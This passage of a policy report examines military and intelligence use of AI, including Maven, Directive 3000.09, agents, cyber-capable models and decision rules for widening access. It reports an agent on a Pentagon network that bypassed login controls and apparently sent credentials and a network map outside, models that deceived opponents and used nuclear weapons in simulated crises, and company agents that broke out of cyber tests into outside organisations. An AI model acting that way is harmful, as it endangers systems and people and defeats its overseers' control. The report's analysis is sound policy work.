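Reviewers who are short of time could protect themselves by trusting the software less. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied whether people accept a computer's answer too readily (automation bias) or reject it too readily (algorithm aversion). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Respondents gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

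People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little deferred to it most, and this bias levelled off among those who knew a lot. People's responses also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

The respondents were members of the public, and no lives depended on whether they identified an aircraft correctly. Trained officers may do better, or they may do worse when tired and under fire. But the result suggests that a short introductory course could be counterproductive if it gives soldiers confidence in AI without teaching them how it fails. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that service members need to recognise when they should not hand a decision to a machine. The Pentagon office that helps with this education may remain understaffed for now, because officials told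 auditors they were unlikely to fill its vacant posts during a reorganisation.

### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies gave language models the role of national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. In each game, eight copies of one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences.

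All five models showed some tendency to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they built up arms even when nobody had attacked. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which armed forces would be unlikely to deploy. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly as an early warning and for its method, which others could repeat.

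Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more demanding test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced a planned action and then chose one, which could be different. The models deceived one another and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, although some reduced the violence.

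GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games with no time limit but escalated sharply when a deadline approached. This is the most useful finding for command systems because, if a model's advice changes when time runs short, tests without time pressure will miss the change, and officers will see it when they have the least time to object.

These games cannot show how likely a nuclear war is. The designers made nuclear weapons an option at every turn, and a model may treat the crisis as a strategy game in which nobody dies. Neither study compared the models with people playing the same games, so neither shows that the models are more warlike than human leaders. The models also made the final decisions themselves, whereas a staff officer using Maven sees a recommendation alongside other officers' views. Nobody has published a test of how real commanders respond to a recommendation to escalate in a war.

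### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Defense One wrote in March that department policy still required people to select all targets. Cooper said of Iran that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. The standing rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is looser. The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department may build such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can come well before the attack, for example when a commander decides where and for how long to switch a weapon on.

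Most autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. Emil Michael, one of the reviewers before development, is also responsible for getting AI into use quickly. Supervised systems are exempt if they defend a ship or base against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous-weapon waivers among the notable parts of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

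None of this applies to software that only advises. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. With Maven, a person gives the order, so the system doesn't need the directive's special review, even if that person has 18 seconds to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, argues that this wider use of AI in operations is now a more urgent issue than autonomy. The evidence from Gaza and Iran supports that view, since the disputes there concern lists and recommendations.

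A House version of the next defence bill would begin to close the gap. It would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such guidelines could set a minimum review time or require commanders to record how often they reject a recommendation. A rejection rate near zero would be a warning sign, but it could also mean the software was very good, so auditors would have to recheck a sample of approved targets.

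### Battle-management agents and the auditors' findings

AI agents make the boundary between advice and action harder to maintain. Hegseth's January strategy included a project on agents for battle management. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described one such tool and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS list a "Maven Agent Studio" that gives interactive assistants organisational data and tools. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force also builds tools on Maven with the units that will use them.

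Suppose an agent detects that a launcher has moved, finds a closer aircraft and drafts a new order. As long as an officer has to press a button to send the order, the agent is giving advice. If a headquarters lets the agent send such orders to an armed drone on its own, the combined system selects and attacks a target without further human action and arguably falls under the directive. This change might be just a software setting, which is much easier to overlook than a new missile.

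GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, counted 378 uses of AI that parts of the department had reported by February. The auditors looked at a selection, including target recognition and AI agents. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty lists several of the projects in its summary:

- sensors on the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle that detect and track enemy drones;
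- target recognition on the Navy's uncrewed vessels;
- CHAOS, a Special Operations Command system that lets air and sea drones from different makers work together autonomously;
- a network of AI agents to help Marine battalions and smaller units decide what to do in heavy fighting when they have lost contact with their commanders.

The Marine project shows why a military would want such agents and why they are risky. A cut-off unit may have no other staff to consult, so even mediocre advice could save lives, but it also has nobody outside to notice when the advice is wrong.

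Officials on 10 projects answered the auditors' survey, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which the teams can now try to reduce. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most of the teams had at least begun to apply the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not have settled such questions. The 10 projects are also too few to show much about the other 368.

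The department has also changed what it means by responsible AI. Its 2022 plan treated testing and trust as ways to get useful systems adopted sooner. GAO reports that the January 2026 strategy made Hegseth's demand for models without suppliers' usage limits part of responsible AI. A project can meet that demand without measuring how often its users accept bad recommendations.

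## 2026: AI agents, cyber capability and network connections

### Why an agent needs more connections than a chatbot

Army recruiters can ask a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star which waiver an applicant needs and how to process it. According to MeriTalk, the chatbot draws on a curated set of approved Army procedures and system guidance. It probably needs access to little else, because the recruiter still files the waiver. An AI agent that filed it would need an interface to the recruiting system, an account with permission to change the applicant's record, and perhaps an email address to follow up on a missing signature.

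Before the Pentagon began removing it, Claude worked on classified networks in much the same way as Staff Sgt. Star. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes it as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and was not connected to "effectors", the military's word for weapons and other equipment that acts on the outside world.

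These limits contain the damage from a bad answer, but people have to move information to and from the model themselves. The official who told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems blamed the gap on connections that GenAI.mil lacked, including an API, which would let other software send requests to the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this official has 60 emails to read and must copy something from each into a spreadsheet. Each email takes one minute to read and three to copy, so the whole task takes four hours. A chatbot that did the reading instantly would still leave three hours of copying. An agent with access to the inbox and the spreadsheet could do both, and the official might spend 20 minutes checking the result. The agent would save 220 minutes, 160 more than the chatbot, because it is connected to both systems.

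The actual time savings are less certain, because nobody has published independent timings of this official's work or of the Army workflow that an agent cut from 100 hours to 15, according to the agent's builders.

Better models make these connections more attractive because an agent's mistakes accumulate over a task. If a task has 20 steps and one error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 36% of such tasks. At 99.5% per step, it will finish 90%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the difference may be smaller. Still, a modest improvement in a model can make an office want to connect its database to an agent it previously wouldn't have trusted.

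Some managers are adding to the demand. Another official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly to make them practise using it. In July the GenAI Task Force taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build agents. Sailors who learn this will presumably want their agents to have access to the systems they use every day.

### What a borrowed login gives away

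The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it a person's login. The agent can then do whatever that person can, including things the task doesn't require, and the system's logs record its actions under the person's name. A separate account is safer, because an administrator can limit it to the necessary records, make it expire after a week and tell which actions were the agent's. But someone has to set up and approve that account, and a team that has already waited months for an authorization to operate may prefer to use a person's login.

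To steal data through an agent, an outsider usually needs the agent to be able to access secrets, read text the outsider controls, and send data out. The recruiting agent would meet all three conditions if it could open medical records, read email from strangers and reply to them. The Army could block its access to medical records, let it read email only from official addresses, or have a recruiter send each reply. Any of these restrictions would make theft much harder, but would also prevent the agent from doing some of its intended work.

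### The contractor's agent on NIPRNet

On 29 October 2026 WIRED reported that an agent had run on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, for about two months with a contractor's login and a route to the internet. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, summarises what WIRED's sources described:

1. A contractor for the consulting company Accenture connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a system that several intelligence agencies use. The system holds controlled unclassified information.
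2. The contractor gave the agent a login so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. It thereby gained administrative access and could get around the normal login controls.
3. The agent wrote code and saved it in the system.
4. It needed the internet for its tasks, and while using it appears to have sent the login, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged the website as high risk because a flaw there could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. According to IBTimes UK, there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case or reached the Secret and Top Secret networks.

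A network map alone could help an intruder find the most important machines. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, also warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system, then differently once somebody moved it to a classified one without adequate review. That possibility is why an incident on NIPRNet can matter to networks with no direct link to the internet.

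Accenture said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It did not say who had investigated them, or whether its denial covered the connection itself. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems, and Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified WIRED's account. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, while Accenture has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts to protect. The allegations are therefore unproven, and the system's access logs would be the best way to check them.

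The sources also said that Accenture should have reported the incident within 72 hours but at first did not report it. Some defence contracts set that deadline. Nobody has publicly established whether it applied here, and Accenture says it met its obligations.

If the account is right, the contractor wanted help with ordinary work, which supports one of the better arguments for wider access. Staff who have a capable, approved agent have less reason to bring their own. Suppliers had responded to the Space Force's 2023 pause on public chatbots by building approved services. An approved agent with a limited account and good logs could be much safer than a secret one with an administrator's password, even though the approved agent would officially have wider access than anything staff had before.

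### Why the best flaw-finders are both wanted and restricted

People can use knowledge of a software flaw to fix it or to break in through it. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an interest in both, because it protects the government's most sensitive systems and also breaks into foreign ones. When the agency finds an unknown flaw in a popular program, it can tell the maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and use it to spy.

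A hidden flaw stays useful for less time when more organisations are looking for it. Suppose each organisation with a powerful model has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in a given month, independently of the others. If five organisations have the model, there is a 59% chance that none of them finds the flaw that month. If 50 have it, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A wider release therefore helps defenders who can fix flaws quickly, but it also makes others more likely to find the flaws a spy agency has kept secret. It also gives the model to more people who might misuse it.

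So an intelligence agency has reason to want such a model early and to want few others to have it. Keeping the model from criminals and foreign services is a good public reason for the same policy, so it is hard to tell which reason matters more.

In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described models such as Anthropic's Mythos as "cyber weapons". He said their makers had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Michael had spent the winter opposing Anthropic's limits on military use. These positions are compatible if he wanted companies to control who else gets a model but not how the Pentagon uses it.

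### Mythos inside the government

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. Harris and Cho count about 50 partners and attribute the limited release to the model's advanced ability to find and exploit flaws. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* reports that, by early June, Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations and said its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The flaw count is Anthropic's own, but even a much smaller number would have interested an agency that both protects and attacks networks.

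The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had by then excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 19 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) nevertheless cited two sources who said that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of them said that other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this. On 21 April a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, did not have the model.

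| Organisation | Reported access to Mythos | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using the Preview by April; parts of the agency lost Mythos 5 in June | Unnamed sources and several press reports |
| Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Testing the Preview in April | Press reports |
| CISA | None in April, though Anthropic had briefed it | Unnamed sources; an Anthropic official on the briefing |
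| The NSA's British counterparts | Through Britain's AI Security Institute | Their own statement |

The NSA's access to Mythos is fairly well established, because several outlets reported it over more than two months and Judge Lin found that agencies were discussing or using the model soon after the exclusion. Much less is known about what the NSA did with it. Axios noted that other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems for flaws. The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using it for offensive operations, and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that it was unclear whether those engineers took part in active operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

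Such work would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's limits, because its terms for defence users already allowed offensive cyber operations.

The Decoder also reports that the Pentagon's ban did not cover the NSA's supply of Mythos. An exemption in the Pentagon's removal memo may explain this. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, could exempt mission-critical work that directly supported national security if "no viable alternative" existed and the office requesting the exemption submitted a plan to reduce the risk. No public document confirms that the NSA received this exemption.

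If it did, the department judged that going without the best model would be worse than relying on a supplier it had officially called unsafe. That could be reasonable, since a small team of experts can watch one model much more closely than the department can watch a product on all its systems. But it is harder to reconcile with the memo's claim that Anthropic's AI posed an "unacceptable" risk on every departmental network.

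The case for an exemption would also weaken as rivals caught up. By late April, OpenAI was offering federal, state and foreign governments a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer at US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, says the command's operators were "very well set" for what they needed. He favoured companies whose products work with any model. Such products let a command replace a supplier without rebuilding its tools, but they help little if only one model can do the job.

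CISA's position was more worrying, because hospitals, water utilities and civilian ministries need someone to find the flaws in their systems and help fix them. They cannot break into foreign networks, so they gain nothing if the NSA uses Mythos only to spy. The administration had spent the previous year cutting CISA's capacity, and Axios could not establish whether the cuts had slowed the agency's efforts to obtain the model.

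### Executive Order 14409

Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. In the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), starts with defensive measures. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to help civilian agencies, states and bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and organise the distribution of fixes.

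Such a clearinghouse matters because models can find flaws faster than people can fix them. If each of Anthropic's 10,000 flaws took an engineer one day to fix, 40 engineers would need about a year to fix them all. Without coordination, several organisations could work on the same flaw while a more dangerous one remained unfixed.

The order also gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for testing new models. The NSA director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a fixed, classified set of tests that measure their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

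Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that its testing section doesn't authorise any compulsory licence for new models. But Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that a company cannot opt out of the label. The NSA applies it using a benchmark "you can't see or contest", he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quotes. The NSA can reply that foreign hackers would learn from a public benchmark which abilities the agency considers most dangerous, and that developers could train their models to score low on it. The order itself also attaches few consequences to the label. Koopman's objection would be much stronger if another department later used the label to decide which models to restrict.

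The arrangement moved some of the government's model testing from a civilian office to the NSA. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. Commerce has its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office then asked about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are correct, outsiders lost a source of evidence about frontier models just as the NSA began testing them in secret.

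The NSA would also have reason to test a new model both to assess how dangerous it was and to learn what it could do for the agency's own operations. The order makes early access subject to "use" requirements, so a developer might insist that officials only test the model. But the order doesn't forbid the NSA from using the model to look for flaws in foreign systems during those 30 days. A developer that objected could refuse to take part, but that might damage its relations with an important customer.

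In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies had joined the programme. Such broad access seems sensible, because the agency cannot defend against a model it has never examined. But Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House had told developers the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That seems backwards on security grounds alone, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas it can withdraw a service it runs itself. The administration wanted American open models to spread worldwide, and may have feared that tests would put developers off.

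### Eighteen days of export controls

The government soon also imposed a compulsory restriction. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and a related model, Fable 5, to the public. Harris and Cho report that three days later the Commerce Department required the company to restrict access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

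The rule covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of everyone who used its models, so the restriction on foreigners ended up restricting Americans too. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The controls named only the two new models, so they did not require the agency to give up Mythos Preview. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

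Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of a model on a closed network, so the affected parts of the NSA were probably using a service that the company still controlled, unless the agency stopped using its own copy to comply with the rule. A connected service gets new models sooner, but the agency can lose access overnight for reasons unrelated to its work. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might disable a model during an operation, but here the company disabled the models in response to a government order.

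The episode may also have made developers feel less free to refuse the NSA early access to their models under the voluntary testing programme. Ten days after Trump ruled out compulsory licences under his order, another part of his administration had effectively taken two models off the market.

### GPT-6 Astra and the summer's incidents

OpenAI reached a similar point in September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI planned to give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Although the rating is public, OpenAI was assessing its own product. Nobody can check the NSA's benchmark, which does come from outside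 the company.

By then, AI companies' agents had caused incidents outside the companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The companies were testing these agents' hacking abilities, so an office agent that sorts emails is much less likely to do the same. But both companies employ experts on their own models and still failed to keep the agents inside the tests, so a military unit that builds an agent in a few weeks should not assume it will do better.

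### What changed in the rules on agents

Executive Order 14409 mentions agents directly only in its section on crime. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully. This could deter criminals, but it offers little guidance to an officer deciding whether an agent may have a login to a supply database.

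The Pentagon's rules on AI-assisted software development, which took effect on 8 September, are more useful. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* gives the main requirements:

- Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes, and must review and test it about as rigorously as code that people write.
- A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for security or safety.
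- Staff may enter non-public code, configuration scripts or documents only into AI services that run on the department's systems and have its approval.
- An approved service must let officials audit and monitor its use, and its contract must guarantee that the supplier won't use government data to train outside models.

These rules seem to forbid what the contractor allegedly did, since a personal Claude Code account does not run on the department's systems. They took effect seven weeks before WIRED's report, so the report cannot have prompted them. The rules are hard to enforce because an agent that uses a valid login can look like a hardworking employee. The one on NIPRNet allegedly ran for two months.

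A list of approved products can also fail when one of the products changes. Brandon Dixon, a co-founder of the security company Ent, described a hospitality company whose human resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. The company had approved WhatsApp, but not its new AI feature. A military office could make the same mistake after a routine update to its email program. Dixon's company sells security software, but the hospitality case supports his argument that controls must work close enough to the task to interrupt a risky action as it happens.

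The September rules cover the code an agent writes and the data it receives. As MeriTalk describes them, they don't set out what an agent may do with a login once it is connected. Requiring a human to check every action would be simple, but it would remove the speed that makes an agent attractive. If an agent takes 200 actions in a 20-minute job and an official spends 30 seconds approving each, the approvals take 100 minutes. Checking only the five actions that send data outside or change someone's permissions would take two and a half minutes, but the system would have to recognise those actions reliably, even when an attacker had tried to make them look routine.

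## When incentives override restrictions: the cases compared

An official who has to approve all 200 of an agent's actions loses most of the time the agent saves, and so has a reason to relax the rule. A simple inequality describes the choice. A decision-maker widens access when

V > s × L + K.

V is the value of the wider access to the decision-maker. L is the expected loss to everyone, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The decision-maker bears only a share, s, of that loss. They also bear K, the burden of breaking or removing the restriction, such as a reprimand, a lawsuit or the expense of changing supplier.

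### A worked example

In an invented example, a better model raises the value of connecting it to a database from 10 to 30. The expected loss stays at 20, of which the decision-maker bears a quarter, or 5. The penalty for breaking the rule is 20.

| Situation | Value | Cost to the decision-maker | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, with the rule | 10 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Refuse |
| Stronger model, with the rule | 30 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Widen |
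| Weaker model, without the rule | 10 | 5 | Widen |

Without the rule, the decision-maker would connect even the weaker model, gaining 10 while causing an expected loss of 20. Most of that loss would fall on other people, such as those whose records leaked.

Widening access is worthwhile for everyone taken together only when its value exceeds the full loss, L. The decision-maker applies the same standard when K equals the loss that falls on others, (1 − s) × L, which is 15 here. A K of 10 would be too lax, and a K of 20 is slightly too strict because it blocks some widening worth between 20 and 25.

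The loss may also grow as the model improves. If the loss rose to 60 and the value to 40, the decision-maker would compare 40 with 15 + 20 = 35 and widen access, even though the full loss would exceed the value by 20. K would then have to be 45. The same approval procedure can therefore work for a weak model but become inadequate as the model improves.

K also depends on the chance of getting caught. If the penalty for a breach is 20 but officials discover only one breach in four, the expected penalty is 5. Better logs can deter breaches as effectively as a heavier penalty.

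### When widening is justified

Widening access can be worth more than the expected loss and still be a mistake, if a narrower step would bring most of the benefit with much less risk. In the readiness tool example, suppose giving the model exact deployment dates is worth 30 and creates an expected loss of 20, while giving it only the month of each deployment is worth 26 and creates an expected loss of 5. The net gain is 10 with exact dates and 21 with only the months.

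The public also has to benefit. An official whose superiors judge him by how fast he deploys AI gains from each deployment, whether or not it helps the soldiers who use it.

By these tests, Maven's early use on drone video was probably justified, because analysts watched the same footage and operators could disconnect the software. Ukraine had good reason to share combat footage while keeping developers out of the underlying databases. If WIRED's account of the contractor's agent on NIPRNet is right, giving the agent wider access was unjustified, since a limited account would have allowed much of the same work. It is unclear whether Maven's use in Iran was justified, because officials published the number of targets but no error rates.

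The inequality leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the expected loss from connecting a new model to a secret database, so officials have to guess, and those who think they are losing a race may guess badly. Several people usually share the decision, and each sees only part of the risk. Some people follow a rule because they think it is right, regardless of the consequences of breaking it. Powerful officials can also lower K, as Hegseth did by creating a board to waive the department's rules.

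### Six restrictions compared

The table shows scores for six restrictions on five conditions that might explain why they held or gave way. "Cost of removal" means what users would lose without the system or the data. The scores are rough judgments.

| Restriction | Substitute suppliers | Wartime urgency | Legal force | Visibility of breaches | Cost of removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
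| Google's withdrawal from Maven, 2018 | High | Medium | None | Medium | Low | Google left and the work continued |
| Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance, 2025 | High | High | Low | Low until press reports | Medium | Microsoft ended some services; the surveillance probably continued |
| Anthropic's two usage limits, 2026 | Low, then high | High | Low | Low | High, then lower | The Pentagon replaced Claude |
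| Export controls on two Claude models, June 2026 | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | Anthropic obeyed; the government lifted them after 18 days |
| Data owners' refusals, from January 2026 | None | Medium | Low, unless a statute applies | High | Varies | Owners lost the final say |
| Human control of nuclear launch | None needed | Low so far | Medium | Low to foreigners | Low | No known breach |

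The availability of other suppliers explains much about the Google, Microsoft and Anthropic cases. Each company kept its own product out of work it objected to, but its customer could turn to someone else. This doesn't explain the position of data owners. A planning office has little bargaining power over its deployment records, even though nobody else holds them, because the CDAO can order it to release them. If the office were allowed to refuse, it would probably have more bargaining power than any software company.

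War does not always override restrictions. The Pentagon began removing Claude just as American forces were reportedly using it against Iran. It could do this because it spread the removal over months and Maven could run on other models. The National Security Agency reportedly kept Mythos, for which it may have had no equal substitute. War makes commanders want a capable model, but they may not mind which company supplies it.

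Google's weapons pledge had no legal force, yet it lasted more than six years, probably because Google risked losing employees who were willing to resign over a breach. A law would have been harder to drop, but legal force doesn't make a restriction last. The June export controls had legal force, and the Commerce Department could still lift them as quickly as it had imposed them.

The nuclear case is some evidence against the view that restrictions hold only when breaches are visible. A foreign government can't watch how another state's leaders would reach a launch decision, but no state is known to have handed that decision to AI. Leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision for themselves. Microsoft, by contrast, had a customer with strong reasons to break its terms, and journalists had to discover the breach.

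Anthropic obeyed the export controls even though doing so seriously disrupted users, including parts of the National Security Agency that lost a model they were using. Ignoring a binding order would have been easy to detect and would probably have harmed the company much more than obeying it. The disruption to users may still help explain why the controls lasted only 18 days.

Six well-documented disputes can disprove a claim that one condition always decides the result, but they can't show how often restrictions fail. When an authorizing official turns down a risky connection and colleagues accept the decision, the news rarely covers it, so the record probably makes restrictions look weaker than they are.

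### A supplier's limit and a limit on the state

A supplier's limit applies only to its own product. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic could each decide what to take part in, and that choice matters morally even if the work goes on without them. The work would stop only if every capable supplier refused and the state could neither build its own model nor download an openly available one.

A legal limit on the state covers every model the state uses, whoever made it, so a cautious company would not lose business to a less cautious one. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to support legislation as well as a principled one. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI published national security principles in July 2026. They repeat the limits OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain. OpenAI also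 says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, and it described companies' role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone". The article lists as an open question which uses OpenAI wants Congress to restrict.

Limits on the state are weakened by the state having to enforce them against itself. A president can withdraw a presidential rule, and a defence secretary can rewrite a directive. A statute is harder to change, but Congress and the courts still have to find out when officials break it.

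### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments said afterwards that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statements were political commitments that did not define control or provide a way to check it.

The framework Biden's administration had published the month before went further. Its rule on human involvement could cover the handling of warning data as well as the final order, but the rule rested on presidential authority alone.

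Congress put part of the principle into law in December 2024. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 states that, as a matter of US policy, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump cannot repeal that provision by executive order, but it is much weaker than a prohibition because it doesn't forbid a particular system or set a penalty.

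In 2023 a bipartisan group in Congress sought to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put such a ban into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The draft would forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not include a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

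Human control of the launch order still leaves AI free to influence a president in other ways, such as through attack warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 100,000. Over a million days it would give about ten false alarms and one true one, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. A president who knows only that a very accurate system has detected an attack might conclude that the alarm is probably true. Human control is a much better safeguard if people also check the warning against other evidence.

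A ban on AI in targeting would close another gap, since a mistaken target could sit in a war plan for years before a president ordered the strike. But it would also stop planners from using AI to search the same plan for outdated records, a check that might have helped at Minab.

Officials have had less incentive to break the restriction on launch than most other restrictions. People already make the launch decision, so keeping the restriction doesn't require officials to remove a system they depend on. Automation would save a few minutes at most, and a leader whose machine started a nuclear war by mistake would share fully in the disaster. In terms of the inequality, the value is usually small, the loss is enormous and s is close to 1, so even a leader who faced no penalty would refuse to automate the decision.

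Fear of a surprise attack can change that calculation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system meant to allow retaliation even if an attack killed Soviet leaders. A state that expects to have too little time to decide may find automation attractive again. The commitment therefore depends partly on leaders believing that their weapons and chain of command would survive a first strike.

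The understanding that Scott Bessent described in November 2026 would extend human involvement to other military decisions. Most of those decisions lack the conditions that have protected the nuclear rule, because commanders gain from speed every day and many of the people harmed by a mistake are on the other side.

### What the defence bill would change

The Senate committee's draft would turn several disputed limits into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the draft to the dispute with Anthropic in its headline. The draft largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. In addition to prohibiting the use of AI for nuclear launch, their bill prohibits its use for certain warrantless surveillance of people in the United States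 and for lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The last two prohibitions are close to the limits the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic.

The prohibitions are narrower than they first appear. The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems aimed at records an agency has bought, but it exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". Because an agency can buy some records lawfully, the exemption might leave open the gap in the law that worried Amodei. The Arms Control Association notes that other Democratic proposals protect against domestic surveillance more specifically.

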